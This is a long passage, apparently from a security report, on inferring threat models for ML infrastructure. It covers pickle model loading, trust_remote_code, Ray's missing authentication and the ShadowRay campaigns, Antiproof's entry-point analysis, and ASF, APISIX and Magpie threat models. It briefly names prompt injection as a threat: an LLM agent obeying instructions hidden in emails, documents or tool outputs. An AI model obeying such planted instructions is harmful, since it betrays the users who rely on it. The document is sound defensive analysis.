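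Pickle, Python's built-in way to save objects, stores each one as instructions that the loader carries out to rebuild it. These instructions can call almost any Python function, so loading a pickle model file can run an attacker's code. The safetensors format stores only the weights. Hugging Face's *Security Policy* for Transformers, a library that downloads and runs models from the Hugging Face hub, strongly recommends safetensors. PyTorch also offers a restricted loader for pickle files that permits only a short list of functions. PyTorch's maintainers call this loader secure "to our knowledge" but say it has a larger attack surface than safetensors.

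By offering a restricted loader, PyTorch's maintainers in effect promise to treat the file as data. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) describes a flaw that let a file run code despite the restriction, rated 9.3 for severity and fixed in version 2.6.0. NVD's *CVE-2026-24747*, from the US database, describes a later flaw that let a crafted file corrupt memory in the restricted loader and potentially run code, until version 2.10.0 fixed it. If a user turns the restriction off and a file runs code, the maintainers regard that as expected behaviour. The harm may be the same, but whether the maintainers treat it as a vulnerability depends on one option in the loading command.

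The argument that the operator chose to run a program assumes the operator knew that loading a model could run one. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *PICKLEBALL* that 44.9 percent of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained pickle files in March 2025. Of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle, 219 (15.4 percent) had at least one model that used functions the restricted loader forbids. Some libraries, such as the text-processing library flair, get round this by switching the restriction off themselves. Flair's users call an ordinary loading function and may not know that they have agreed to run a program.

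Code shipped with the weights raises the same question more openly. New model designs often need their own Python files, and users can let the Transformers library run them by enabling the `trust_remote_code` setting. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) analysed around 45,000 repositories with such code on five model hubs. They point out that the code runs with the same privileges as any other Python program the user starts. The setting shows whether a user is treating the repository as a program or expects to receive only data.

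Two flaws in 2026 broke that expectation. According to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026), a model's configuration file could run code during an ordinary load even when the user had refused remote code. The CERT Coordination Center's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (2026) reports that the library saved a publisher's Python files to the user's disk before it checked for permission. Saving a file is less serious than running it, but the publisher could still put files on the disk of a user who might have refused them.

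On the laptop, the publisher controls the model file whatever the developer's settings are. The settings determine whether code execution counts as a flaw. On the private cluster, the verdict is "no" because administrators have reviewed the files. That review has to cover the exact files, not just the publisher's name, because the threats Siddiq and colleagues list include hijacked accounts and tampered download caches. On the public service, the customer chooses the uploaded adapter and the operator bears the consequences, so it makes little sense to call the adapter a program that the operator chose to run.

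### Settings and environment variables

Analysts tend to trust a system's settings because the operator normally writes them. Shakevsky and colleagues give a counterexample from telnetd, an old program for logging in to a machine remotely. It let the remote client set an environment variable, a named value that programs read from the environment they run in, and passed that value to the login program without sanitizing it. An attacker could therefore log in as the administrator without a password, and the flaw affected more than 212,000 devices on the internet. An analyst who assumed that environment variables come from the operator would have missed it.

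Similarly, the model's publisher wrote the configuration file in the Transformers flaw. Analysts should therefore classify a setting by who wrote it, not by its name or location.

Settings also determine which other inputs exist. vLLM can open a second network interface, which is off by default and has no authentication. It listens at the same address as the main API but on a different port, so a gateway that filters only the main port does not protect the second. The operator can also load plugins that add new web addresses to the server, and vLLM's maintainers warn that a faulty or malicious plugin could silently replace an existing address. An inventory based on the default configuration may therefore miss inputs that the running server accepts.

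Environment variables can also carry secrets across a boundary in the other direction. When vLLM uses Ray to run across several machines, one of its modes copies all but a few environment variables from the main process to the workers. If the administrators of the private cluster keep a storage password only on the main server, the workers may receive it anyway. Anyone who can run programs on a worker under the same operating-system user as vLLM might then be able to read the password, which affects the analyst's list of what that person can already do.

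### Retrieved documents and tool outputs

An attacker who writes a document may never use the system that reads it. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, calls this attacker a malicious content provider. It places external content and tool outputs outside the trusted part of the system, and advises operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

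Whether an attacker controls an organisation's own document collection is contested. Dehghantanha and Homayoun count the storage and indexing of such collections as trusted, and contrast outside content with documents that someone has vetted and put under access control. But they also list poisoned collections among the attacks, for attackers who can get a document in. These positions are consistent if trust depends on who can edit the documents. For the manuals on the private cluster, the answer is "no" because only administrators can change them. If the company moved the same manuals to a wiki that all staff can edit, the answer would become "yes", even though the cluster's software hadn't changed.

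A tool that queries a database may return a note that an administrator wrote or a complaint that a customer typed into a web form. Only the complaint is attacker-controlled, even though both come from the same database. Marking a whole tool as trusted or untrusted is therefore too coarse when its records have different authors.

### From the list of inputs to the code

The last step is to trace each attacker-controlled input to the code that handles it. Researchers can automate this with a call graph, a map of which functions call which others. They look for dangerous calls, such as one that runs a system command, and check whether an attacker's input could reach them.

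Shakevsky and colleagues use a simple rule for this in Antiproof. Let E be the set of functions that the program can reach from attacker-controlled entry points, and let S be the set of functions that lead to a particular dangerous call. The call is a candidate for further testing if the two sets overlap:

**S ∩ E ≠ ∅**

Suppose that, in a much simpler version of the two-node server, `handle_request` leads to an image decoder, while `receive_from_worker` and `load_model` both lead to a dangerous call that rebuilds serialized objects. For that call, S contains `receive_from_worker` and `load_model`. On the private cluster, the attacker controls only API requests, so E contains `handle_request` and the decoder. The sets don't overlap, so the call is not a candidate. On the laptop, the attacker controls worker messages and model files but not requests, so E contains both functions in S and the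 call becomes a candidate.

An ordinary call graph would miss connections like the one in telnetd, where one part of the program writes the environment variable and another reads it, with no direct call between them. Antiproof adds an artificial link between code that writes a variable and code that reads it, so the search can pass from the network input to the login command. This automates part of the advice to follow attacker-controlled data and anything programs derive from it.

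The overlap shows that a route through the code exists, but not that the attacker's data gets through or that no check along the way makes it harmless. Antiproof accepts many false alarms here and relies on later tests to remove them. Siddiq and colleagues use a similar method to narrow their search. They start from the Python files that run when someone loads a model and follow the calls from there, which excludes scripts that are only stored in the same repository.

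Shakevsky and colleagues tested the effect of the entry-point list by switching off the component that finds entry points and repeating their scan of 66 known vulnerabilities. The number of candidates rose from 32,705 to 47,280, or from about 500 to about 720 per vulnerability, and the scan took 294 seconds instead of 140. Antiproof found 64 of the 66 vulnerabilities both times, so restricting the search to attacker-facing code removed 31 percent of the candidates without reducing the number of vulnerabilities found.

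This evidence is encouraging but limited. The 66 flaws come from bug bounty programmes and a US government list of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. Most presumably have entry points that someone had already recognised, so a search for attacker-facing code ought to keep them. The researchers acknowledge that they would miss a real vulnerability outside the paths they detect. The experiment also didn't vary the deployment. The component searches the source code for places that receive web requests, remote procedure calls and similar input, and the code that receives worker messages is the same on a laptop and on an isolated cluster. Antiproof needs the threat model to tell those cases apart, and it can apply that model when it ranks the candidates.

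At this stage, wrongly marking an input as safe is worse than wrongly marking it as attacker-controlled. The code behind an input marked safe may drop out of the search, and no later test will reveal the error, whereas the opposite mistake only wastes time testing extra candidates. In Antiproof's experiment, searching without any list of entry points produced 45 percent more candidates. That much extra testing is tolerable, so an analyst who can't tell whether a worker port is private should treat it as attacker-controlled.

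## Finding what a project promises, and why the answer is often imprecise

Assuming that an attacker controls every doubtful input is safe but adds testing time. The project's maintainers may already have documented who controls an input, so an analyst should look for their answer before guessing. It may be in any of several documents, and these don't always agree.

### Where maintainers write down their promises

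Some projects keep a threat model file in their code repository. *threat model files and documentation found in public github repos* (andrew, 2025) lists many such files, including one for llm-d, which spreads LLM work across a Kubernetes cluster. But a file's name doesn't reliably show whether it is authoritative. The same list contains blog posts, coursework and copies of one Chromium document in other organisations' repositories. The threat model for the database TiKV is in a Cloud Native Computing Foundation repository rather than TiKV's own. Envoy Gateway has separate copies for versions 1.0 and 1.4, so a reader needs the one that matches the installed version.

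A security policy explains how to report a flaw and often which flaws the maintainers accept as vulnerabilities. PyTorch's policy, for example, excludes code execution by someone on the workers' network. Deployment guides describe the network and settings that the maintainers expect. Bug bounty rules list the attacks that a company will pay to hear about. Advisories, the public notices of a flaw and its fix, show which flaws the maintainers have accepted as vulnerabilities.

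Kohnfelder and Shostack count anything that answers the four questions as a threat model, whatever its title. One of their examples is the "Risks and Mitigations" FAQ that Apple and Google published for their COVID-19 exposure notification system.

### Which document to believe

The analyst should first set aside statements about other versions and other products. Anyscale, which develops Ray, also sells a hosted version, which had authentication switched on when the open-source version had none. A statement about either version's authentication would mislead an analyst who is modelling the other.

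For what remains, a defensible order of trust is:

1. An explicit statement about the boundary in question, in a threat model file or security policy. If two such statements conflict, the newer one wins.
2. Past advisories and the maintainers' replies to earlier reports.
3. Bug bounty rules.
4. Deployment guides and example configurations.

Ranking these sources takes some judgement. If a policy rules out a kind of attack but the maintainers have since published several advisories for it, the policy is probably out of date and the advisories are the better guide. A fix without an advisory is weaker evidence, because maintainers also fix bugs that they don't regard as vulnerabilities. What a bounty programme includes is more informative than what it excludes, because a company that pays for reports of an attack clearly cares about it, but may exclude another attack only to save money.

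Deployment guides come last because the people who write them are trying to get the software running and may not have an attacker in mind, but the guides are good evidence of how people will install it. An analyst who wants to know what strangers can reach, rather than what the maintainers promise to defend, should start with the guides and examples.

The absence of a threat from any of these documents is hard to interpret. Kohnfelder and Shostack warn that if a publisher removes a threat from the public version, outsiders will think nobody anticipated it. An analyst shouldn't assume that the maintainers have declared a missing threat out of scope.

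### Why so few developers write a threat model

Shakevsky and colleagues used LLM agents because the systems they examined had no precise threat models. At least one of their 50 projects, Kubernetes, did have a written threat model, which Kohnfelder and Shostack list as coming from a 2019 audit. But a written threat model can be too old or too general to use in judging a particular report.

Kaur, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Threat modeling is very formal, it's very technical*, studied how open-source developers deal with threats. They learned from informal conversations with four open-source professionals that projects rarely share their threat models, so they interviewed developers instead of analysing published documents. They interviewed 28 people and kept 25 of the interviews, which lasted about an hour on average. The participants averaged almost 13 years' experience in open source.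 To avoid steering them, the interviewers first asked how they looked for "threats/vulnerabilities/security issues" and introduced the term "threat modeling" only later.

Almost all of the 25 participants (22 to 24, on the researchers' scale) worked ad hoc, considering threats when a change seemed to call for it, often with a mental list of common problems. One regularly used STRIDE, and another used attack trees, which break an attacker's goal into steps. More than half had at least one project for which they did no threat modelling at all.

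Ad hoc threat modeling leaves outsiders little to read, though it may still be good work. Kaur and colleagues did not measure its quality. About half of their participants mainly recorded threats in issue trackers, the public lists of bugs and tasks that most projects keep. Each threat is a separate item there, so no one can see the whole model. Others discussed threats only in private, and one kept the documents "only on my hard drive". An LLM agent that reads the manual and the security policy but not the issue tracker would miss much of what these developers had written down.

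The participants gave several reasons for working this way:

- **Time and enthusiasm.** Many contributors are volunteers. One participant said that threat modelling doesn't sound like much fun, and another expected a formal process to put people off contributing.
- **Expertise.** Only company-backed projects relied on security specialists. Without one, some participants thought that a structured method would add work and perhaps false confidence.
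- **Scattered, changing teams.** Contributors add features that the original designers never planned for, so an older threat model may not cover them. One participant recalled a colleague who had listed a project's operational threats alone, before the team disappeared.
- **Upkeep.** Code changes quickly, and several participants did not want to maintain a document that nobody might read.

Some projects also start as hobbies. One developer saw no point in building the most secure product if nobody used it. That is reasonable at the start, but it leaves security lacking if the project becomes popular.

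The researchers looked especially for people who worked on security-related projects, and they excluded developers who never thought about threats. They therefore regard their results as an upper bound on how common threat modelling is, and it is probably rarer elsewhere. They also think that participants overestimated how much time structured methods take, since a team can apply STRIDE to one component in a short session. A few participants already used ChatGPT as a shortcut, and one relied on it alone to identify threats during design.

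Funding helps projects write threat models, but they don't necessarily share them. At one large company-backed project in the study, the security team wrote a threat model and turned it into a checklist for every developer, but a participant preferred to keep the details private. GitLab's *Threat Modeling HowTo* describes an AI agent that helps staff draft threat models, and the finished ones go into an internal repository.

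### A component's authors don't know where it will run

Even a team with time and experts can't foresee every deployment of a general-purpose component. Kohnfelder and Shostack point out that the load needed to deny service depends on the resources available. A leaked transaction number may be harmless, while a leaked US social security number can be used for fraud. Harm also depends on whose perspective the analyst takes. In their example, only healthcare staff configure a wireless medical implant, but the patient suffers a serious loss of privacy if it constantly broadcasts personal data.

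Kubernetes has the same difficulty with AI workloads. CNCF describes an operator who runs Ollama, a server for language models, on a Kubernetes cluster and connects a chat interface to it. Everything looks healthy because Kubernetes schedules and isolates programs without any information about what they do. Its maintainers can make promises about the isolation between containers, but not that a model inside one will ignore a hostile prompt.

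For this reason, a project can't give every user the same answer, but its answer should still be precise. Maintainers can make conditional promises, such as "if only trusted users can reach this port, we will treat the following as vulnerabilities". Ray's maintainers partly do this by dividing duties between platform providers, who must supply an isolated network, and developers, who must run only trusted code and decide which applications need separate clusters.

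A vendor can supply protections that a project leaves to its users. Red Hat's *Implementing best practices* describes a network policy that the company's OpenShift AI 3.0 platform enforces on Ray clusters by default. An analyst has better grounds for treating the network as controlled on that platform than on a cluster where network control is only an instruction in the manual.

### The argument over publishing

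Kohnfelder and Shostack want companies and open-source projects to publish their threat models. They argue that publishing an existing model takes little extra work and saves every customer from reconstructing it. A customer can compare the threats the designers anticipated with those that matter in its own environment, and can see which inputs the component already checks. Published models also help researchers look for flaws and test fixes. Many objections to the COVID-19 exposure system, they say, were based on imagined designs, and the public document addressed them.

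Their evidence consists of examples and professional experience, and they did no formal survey. Both have written books on threat modelling, and Shostack co-wrote one of the examples. The benefits are plausible, but nobody has yet measured them. Both writers acknowledge this when they call for research on impacts and costs.

Kohnfelder and Shostack reject the objection that publishing a threat model helps attackers, because the document explains how the designers secured a product, not how to break it. If publishing it would help an attacker, they argue, the product probably has a real weakness, which the designers should fix instead of hiding. They cite the old principle of open design, under which security should never depend on keeping the design secret. Secrecy also did not protect Iran's Natanz nuclear facility from the Stuxnet malware. Publishers can still remove trade secrets, staff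 names and links to internal bug reports.

Kohnfelder and Shostack concede that any disclosure may help attackers a little and that publication makes a missing defence easier to find. The hardest case is a product already in use that its maker can't repair without breaking compatibility with older systems. Kohnfelder and Shostack would tell customers about the weakness so that they can plan an upgrade, but attackers would learn of it at the same time, and some customers can't upgrade quickly. The objection is strong for such products but much weaker for open-source infrastructure, because a determined attacker can already study the code, while most operators have no time to do so.

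Kohnfelder and Shostack report that from late 2027, Article 13(4) of the EU Cyber Resilience Act will require the makers of many technology products to include a cybersecurity risk assessment in their technical documentation. They call this "tantamount" to requiring publication, but the words they quote don't say that the public must be able to read the documentation. Their own paper includes a counterexample. Companies that sell medical devices in the US already give threat models to regulators, yet Kohnfelder and Shostack still have to urge them to publish.

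Annex II of the same law comes closer to what an analyst needs. It requires the information that accompanies a product to cover known or foreseeable circumstances that may lead to significant cybersecurity risks, including under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Even a short list would show which deployments the manufacturer considers dangerous. But the duty falls on manufacturers, so it may do little for projects that unpaid volunteers maintain.

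### The Ray dispute

Ray's maintainers published their main assumption, but a dispute still followed and has lasted three years. In late 2023, Bishop Fox, Sierra Haex and Protect AI reported five flaws in Ray. Anyscale replied on 30 November in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023). It had fixed four of the flaws but called them bugs rather than vulnerabilities.

Its reasoning matches the new-capability test. One bug let a malformed web request run code through Ray's dashboard. The bug gives no one a new capability, because running submitted code is Ray's purpose, and anyone who can send the dashboard a request can already submit the same code.

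Under this argument, everything depends on the remaining report, CVE-2023-48022, which described Ray's failure to check who was submitting a job. Anyscale said this was not a bug because Ray's security boundary lies outside the cluster and operators must keep untrusted machines away. The company had considered adding authentication but feared that users would trust it too much and neglect network security. It accepted that "reasonable minds can differ" and promised to add authentication in a later release.

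Attackers had probably started before the reports became public. In March 2024, Oligo Security's *ShadowRay* described a campaign against exposed Ray servers and dated its earliest traces to 5 September 2023. Many of the intruders used the machines to mine cryptocurrency. The compromised servers held database passwords, private login keys and access tokens for services such as OpenAI, Stripe and Slack. Some Hugging Face tokens would have let an intruder replace a company's models with altered ones. MITRE's *ShadowRay* entry, part of its public catalogue of attacks, lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the sectors affected.

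Oligo Security praised Anyscale's openness but argued that the dispute itself had left users exposed. The CVE programme takes no side when it marks an entry as disputed. Yet many scanning tools skip disputed entries, and Google's OSV database did not list this one at the time, so a company that relied on such a tool would have received no warning.

Oligo's researchers also found that Ray's Kubernetes deployment guide encouraged people to make the dashboard listen on every network interface. That setting leaves the firewall as the only protection, although it doesn't put a server on the internet by itself, and other machines in a cluster may need the access. Someone who followed the guide without reading the security page might not know they were relying on the firewall alone. An analyst who ranks the security page above the guide would describe Anyscale's promise correctly but would be wrong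 about many installations.

In its response, *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022*, Anyscale called the affected clusters misconfigured and offered a free tool that checks for open ports, but warned that a clean result did not guarantee that every port was closed.

The attacks resumed on a larger scale. Oligo Security attributes the campaign it found in November 2025 to different attackers, who may have been active since September 2024. They used Ray's own scheduling features to spread through each cluster. Oligo says the attackers used Ray's features as designed, and calls the problem "a configuration vulnerability at scale". It counted more than 200,000 exposed servers, but some were honeypots (decoys set up to attract attackers), so the number of real installations at risk is lower.

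The two sides therefore largely agree about what happened and disagree about who should have prevented it. The maintainers have a good case on the definition, because they stated their assumption openly and any service built to run other people's code has to trust someone. According to the entry's history on the tracking site OpenCVE, the CVE programme accepted the same security model when it rejected the second entry about Ray's defaults. The critics also have a good case, based on the consequences. After March 2024, the exposure of Ray servers to the internet was foreseeable, and a warning in the manual had clearly not been enough. Anyone sorting reports about Ray needs a way to record both judgements, because neither "valid" nor "invalid" captures them.

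A later flaw showed that the trusted-network assumption can fail even when the operator follows the manual. Saglam (2026), writing for Anyscale in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, explains that a malicious web page could use a developer's browser to pass commands to Ray on the same laptop, even if the developer had exposed nothing to the internet. The attacker clearly gained a capability here, and the maintainers accepted the report and fixed the flaw in version 2.52.0, released on 26 November 2025.

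On 17 August 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added this flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. Federal agencies had three days to fix it (SC Media, *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution*, 2026). The deadline applied to the browser flaw, not the missing authentication, although both let a stranger run code through Ray. Saglam recommended turning on Ray's optional tokens as well as upgrading, because a hostile web page can't read or guess them.

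Anyscale has since moved much closer to its critics on the defaults. Ray's documentation describes a change in two stages. Version 2.59 turns on token authentication when a Python script starts a new cluster on its own machine. If someone starts the cluster from the command line and no token exists, Ray still runs without authentication and logs a warning. Version 2.61 turns on authentication by default for every cluster, and according to Ray's development documentation, the same command then fails until the operator creates a token. Operators can still opt out, but Ray then logs a warning that anyone who can reach the cluster's ports can run code on it.

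Ray's maintainers still require a controlled network, but the change affects what a stranger on that network can do without exploiting a flaw. With default settings, the stranger can run code on version 2.52 but not on version 2.61. Bypassing the token check in 2.61 would therefore be a real gain for an attacker, even if the maintainers might argue that tokens were only ever an extra layer. An inferred threat model of Ray needs a version number beside each claim, and a provenance tag showing whether the claim came from the documentation or from a guess.

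## Having LLM agents infer the deployment from official documentation

An LLM agent can tag each claim with a version and its provenance as it reads, if its instructions require it to track where each statement came from. Antiproof's agents infer threat models for dozens of projects, but its developers have published little about how the agents do this.

### What Antiproof discloses

Shakevsky and colleagues have LLM agents infer deployment configurations and trust boundaries from official documentation. They also use LLMs to generate and update a threat model document, which Antiproof uses to classify and prioritise its findings.

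The classification comes before Antiproof spends money on test environments and proofs. The agent that sorts the findings can read the threat model and either discard findings outside it or move them down the queue. Discarding them is cheaper, but if the threat model is wrong, the agent can discard a real vulnerability along with the false alarms. Moving them down the queue is safer if the budget lasts long enough to reach them.

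The paper's appendix contains simplified excerpts from the prompts for the agents that write detectors, prepare test environments, check those environments and attempt proofs, as well as the prompt for the ordinary LLM agents that the researchers used for comparison. It has no prompt for inferring the deployment, and the paper includes no sample threat model or list of the documents the agents read. Another team could therefore imitate Antiproof's testing much more closely than its inference of the deployment.

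The Apache Software Foundation (ASF), a US non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, has published far more about its method. Its *Security scanning at Foundation scale* explains that the ASF used an LLM to scan 230 repositories in August 2026 and invited projects to work through a threat model beforehand. The committees behind 75 projects, with more than 180 repositories between them, signed up. The ASF's security team created the threat models from a template, with the help of a skill (a set of instructions for an LLM agent) from Alpha-Omega, an organisation that funds open-source security work. The team then checked that every threat model was correct and fitted the code.

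### From a version number to a list of questions

The procedure has six steps:

1. Fix the version.
2. Gather the documents.
3. Extract every statement about exposure, authentication, defaults and roles.
4. Choose one or more realistic deployments.
5. Derive the trust boundaries and the attacker-controlled inputs.
6. Record whatever is missing as a question.

Apache APISIX's *Threat Model* (2026) is a good example of the result. APISIX is a gateway that usually keeps its settings in a database called etcd, and operators change them through an Admin API. Jarek Potiuk of the ASF's security team proposed the document to the project. His proposal is labelled "Generated with Claude Code", which is Anthropic's coding agent. He said the first draft drew on public documents, including guides to the Admin API, deployment modes and plugins. Ming Wen, who chairs the committee that runs APISIX, then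 answered 28 open questions.

Choosing a version to model means choosing between a release and the current code. People mostly install releases, so an operator should model the release they run. Maintainers often prefer to model the current code because they can still change it. The threat model of Apache Magpie (2026), a set of agent tools for open-source maintainers, applies to one specific snapshot of the code, labelled 0.9.0.dev. The last release was 0.1.0, so the model may not describe the software that users of that release run. A vulnerability researcher should usually model the latest release. Shakevsky and colleagues, for example, count a flaw as previously unknown only if it affects the latest release at the time of discovery.

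The agent then has to open the documentation for the chosen version, because a web search may lead it to pages for a different version. With Ray, this mistake could give the agent the wrong default for authentication.

Agents already read some of the documents without special instructions. *not a security issue* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that AI scanners read a project's security policy, its contributor guide and anything else that looks like policy. Threat model files are harder to find, because the roughly 500 repositories that Nesbitt collected name them inconsistently and sometimes put them several folders deep. ASF's security team solves this with a file written for agents that points to the security policy, which in turn points to the threat model. In Apache Magpie's *Security workflow skill family*, the skill for checking existing threat models has only one hard requirement, which is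 that an agent can find the threat model mechanically.

An analyst also has to decide whether the agent should look beyond official documents. Someone with authority over the project vouches for every statement in those documents. Forum answers and outsiders' installation guides lack that backing, but they show how people run the software. The agent can collect both if it keeps them separate, using official documents to establish what the project promises and the other sources only as evidence of which deployments exist. ASF's tooling team found that context about a codebase, sometimes including private information about deployment choices, drastically reduced false alarms in its own audits. An outside researcher would not have that private information.

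During extraction, the agent tries to find out who can reach each port, how the system checks identity, which settings apply by default and whom the maintainers trust. For APISIX, it would find that clients connect to one port and operators to another. The Admin API requires a key and by default accepts calls only from the same machine. The maintainers trust operators but not clients.

The agent can copy sentences from the documentation or summarise them. A summary is easier to use, but it may turn a suggestion into a rule, and nobody can spot the change without the original words. The agent should therefore keep both, with the file and section they came from, and any reasons the maintainers give. The policy of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, lists 16 kinds of problem that its maintainers don't treat as security issues, and explains each one. For instance, it lists transfers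 that never end, because applications already need a way to deal with stalled connections. Nesbitt argues that such reasons let a reader apply the list to cases nobody anticipated, whereas a general statement excluding denial of service would have helped much less.

Choosing the deployment takes the most judgement, because the default configuration and the recommended one can lead to different verdicts. Many operators probably never change the defaults, and a researcher can reproduce them exactly by installing the software. Maintainers are more likely to endorse the recommended configuration, so they will find it hard to dismiss a flaw that remains under it.

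By default, the same APISIX installation handles clients' traffic and serves the Admin API. Ming Wen considers this appropriate on internal networks but recommends separating the two when the gateway faces the internet. The APISIX document cites him, not the manuals, as the source of this advice. An agent with only the manuals might therefore have modelled an internet-facing gateway with the two combined, which the maintainers don't recommend.

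Magpie's maintainers instead rule out a report for depending on a non-default setting only if they have listed that setting as unsupported. This criterion covers every configuration that a user may legitimately choose, which suits maintainers who have to answer every report. A researcher with a limited budget can't test all of those configurations. The APISIX document lists nine settings that affect security, which would allow 512 combinations even if each had only two values.

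A practical compromise is to model the default and recommended configurations and add another deployment only where a documented setting changes who can reach an input or what they gain by reaching it. In its staff guide, GitLab likewise tells employees to consider both its hosted service and customers' own installations, because a feature that works well on one may cause outages on the other.

Once the agent has inferred the deployment, it can place the trust boundaries and classify each input by who can write it. It also has to decide how finely to divide the inputs. The APISIX document often classifies single fields. For example, the client controls the request headers, while the operator supplies the private key for encrypted connections. Magpie's maintainers use 12 broad classes, such as email, scanner reports and fetched web pages. Finer divisions give more exact verdicts, but each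 adds a claim that somebody has to confirm.

For each component, the APISIX document also records where an attack has to start. For example, a flaw in a plugin counts only if a client's request can match a route where the operator has enabled that plugin. The answer sometimes depends on the deployment's permissions. On Kubernetes, whether an attacker controls a route's settings depends on who has permission to create routes in the cluster.

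The last step is to deal with what the documents leave out. The agent can guess so that work can continue, or it can stop and ask. Drafts in ASF's format combine the two by keeping each inferred claim in the text under its own tag and adding a matching entry to a list of open questions.

The counts in these drafts give a rough idea of how much documentation leaves out. APISIX's final model has about 70 documented claims and 28 that needed a maintainer, so the public documents supported about 71 percent. For Jackrabbit Oak, a content storage system, the draft that rishabhdaim commented on had 35 documented claims and 28 inferred ones, so 56 percent were documented. Potiuk's draft for Unomi, a system for managing customer data, had about 16 documented and 30 inferred, or 35 percent. Whoever writes the draft decides what counts as one claim, so small differences between these percentages mean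 little.

Ming Wen answered all 28 of APISIX's questions on 15 May 2026. A researcher who scans 50 projects can't count on 50 such replies, so many claims will keep their weaker tags. Getting replies does have a measurable benefit. The Apache Software Foundation reports that scans with a reviewed threat model cost about one-fifth less than those without one, because the scanner did less work rediscovering documented design decisions. The foundation doesn't give details of the comparison, and an agent's unreviewed draft may save less.

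### One record in full

APISIX's sample configuration contains a key for the Admin API that anyone can look up. A comment in the file warns that a fixed token is a security risk and adds, "please update it when you deploy to production environment". An agent could draw two claims from this comment:

| | What operators must do | How to treat a report |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Operators must replace the sample key before production use | A report that depends on the unchanged key describes an operator's mistake and not a vulnerability in APISIX |
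| Source | The comment in the sample configuration | The same comment |
| Tag in a first draft | Documented | Inferred |
| Open question | None | Is the sample key only a convenience for developers, or a default that the maintainers will defend? |
| Answer | None needed | A convenience for developers (Ming Wen, 15 May 2026) |
| Final tag | Documented | Confirmed by a maintainer |

The question's wording is reconstructed from Ming Wen's answer. The comment directly supports the claim about what operators must do. The claim about reports goes beyond the comment, because a warning to operators doesn't establish how the maintainers will judge a report about someone who ignored it. An agent that tagged both claims as documented would present its own conclusion about reports as the project's policy.

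The published APISIX document applies this distinction inconsistently. It tags the exclusion of the unchanged sample key "documented" in the out-of-scope list and "maintainer" in the settings table. "Maintainer" is the better tag. The out-of-scope list describes operators who undo a secure default, but an operator who leaves the sample key in place is keeping a weak default, so the maintainers had to decide that the exclusion still applies.

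An attacker's ability to use the key still depends on the rest of the deployment. By default, only programs on the same machine can call the Admin API, so a stranger on the internet who knows the key can't use it. If an operator opens the Admin API to the internet and keeps the sample key, the stranger can change every route and run code through the gateway. Neither the comment nor Ming Wen's answer gives the number of operators who have done this.

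### How Apache Magpie lays out a threat model

Magpie consists of instructions and programs that maintainers run with an LLM agent on their own computers, for work such as reviewing code and handling security reports. Its threat model of November 2026 follows Alpha-Omega's rubric, which Alpha-Omega maintains separately and which has 19 sections. The table groups them in order:

| Sections | Example from Magpie |
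|---|---|
| Header | The exact version of the code and the state of the review |
| Scope; exclusions | Magpie trusts the maintainer at the keyboard but not the authors of incoming emails |
| Trust boundaries; environment; configurations | Turning off approval prompts is unsupported for skills that change anything, with one exception |
| Inputs; outputs; dependencies | An email is untrusted because any sender can write one |
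| Adversaries | An LLM that obeys instructions hidden in something it has read |
| Claimed properties; disclaimed properties | Magpie drafts emails but never sends them; it does not guarantee that the LLM follows its instructions |
| Users' responsibilities; misuse patterns | The maintainer must read each proposed change before approving it |
| Known non-findings; revision triggers; dispositions | A new kind of component triggers a revision |
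| Open questions; companion files | Whether every change to the main code should need a second person's approval |

When a threat model leaves out a threat, readers can't easily tell whether the maintainers considered it. Magpie's maintainers address this by listing disclaimed properties, which are protections they considered but don't promise. They also list "false friends", features that look like protections but aren't. For example, one component restricts what the agent can do with containers, but the maintainers don't promise that it will stop a program from breaking out of its container.

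Each claimed property comes with its conditions, a severity and the symptom of a violation. Alpha-Omega's list of symptoms includes crashes, leaked information, wrong output and several kinds of memory error. Magpie is made largely of written instructions, so its maintainers left out the memory errors and added symptoms of their own, including an action that nobody approved.

Every claim in Apache Magpie's model has one of four provenance tags:

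- *Documented* means that a file written by the maintainers states the claim. The tag cites the file and section.
- *Maintainer* means that a member of the project's committee has confirmed the claim on the record. The tag includes the month.
- *Assumption* means a cautious default that nobody has approved yet. The tag includes the number of an open question.
- *Inferred* means that someone read the claim from the code, or from the absence of a feature, and the project has not committed to any default. This tag also includes a question number.

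Assumptions and inferences are easy to confuse. Suppose a manual doesn't specify who can reach a port. "Treat the port as public until a maintainer says otherwise" would be an assumption. "The code has no login check, so the port is probably for internal use" would be an inference. The assumption is cautious, but the inference could lead a reviewer to dismiss a real vulnerability. Magpie's maintainers never close a report based on an inference, and under the strict policy they chose, they don't close one based on an assumption either.

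Of the 36 properties claimed in the November 2026 version, 27 are documented and the other 9 have a maintainer's confirmation, so none is still an assumption or inference. All 17 disclaimers are documented. A committee member answered 11 questions for the project, checking each against the code first, and three more questions are still open.

However, a single tag can cover claims with different levels of support. One of the nine confirmed properties is that Magpie's tools send credentials only over verified encrypted connections. Some of the tools' manuals promise this, but the maintainers have confirmed it only as a goal for Magpie as a whole, so they limited the claim to eight named tools. The tag also shows who vouches for a claim, but not how the software enforces it. One documented property is that an installation stops if the chosen version no longer matches the recorded code. When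 someone installs Magpie itself this way, the LLM agent performs the check by following written instructions, and no code enforces it.

Apache Magpie also offers a skill that drafts a first threat model for projects that have none. It works "draft-first", so maintainers correct a document instead of starting with a blank page. This suits volunteers with little time, but readers may mistake a fluent draft for a finished one. Magpie's maintainers rely on the provenance tags to make the approach safe, which works only if readers pay attention to them.

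### Starting from code or from a conversation

Codex Security, OpenAI's tool for finding vulnerabilities, drafts its threat model from the source code. Users can edit the draft as a "project overview", which later scans use as context, according to OpenAI's *Improving the threat model*. OpenAI recommends including entry points and untrusted inputs, trust boundaries and assumptions about authentication, sensitive data and privileged actions, and the areas the team wants reviewed first. Its example is a public interface for changing accounts, which relies on an internal service to check identities. The code would show the call to that service, but a firewall rule kept elsewhere may determine whether the interface is public, so the user may have to add that fact.

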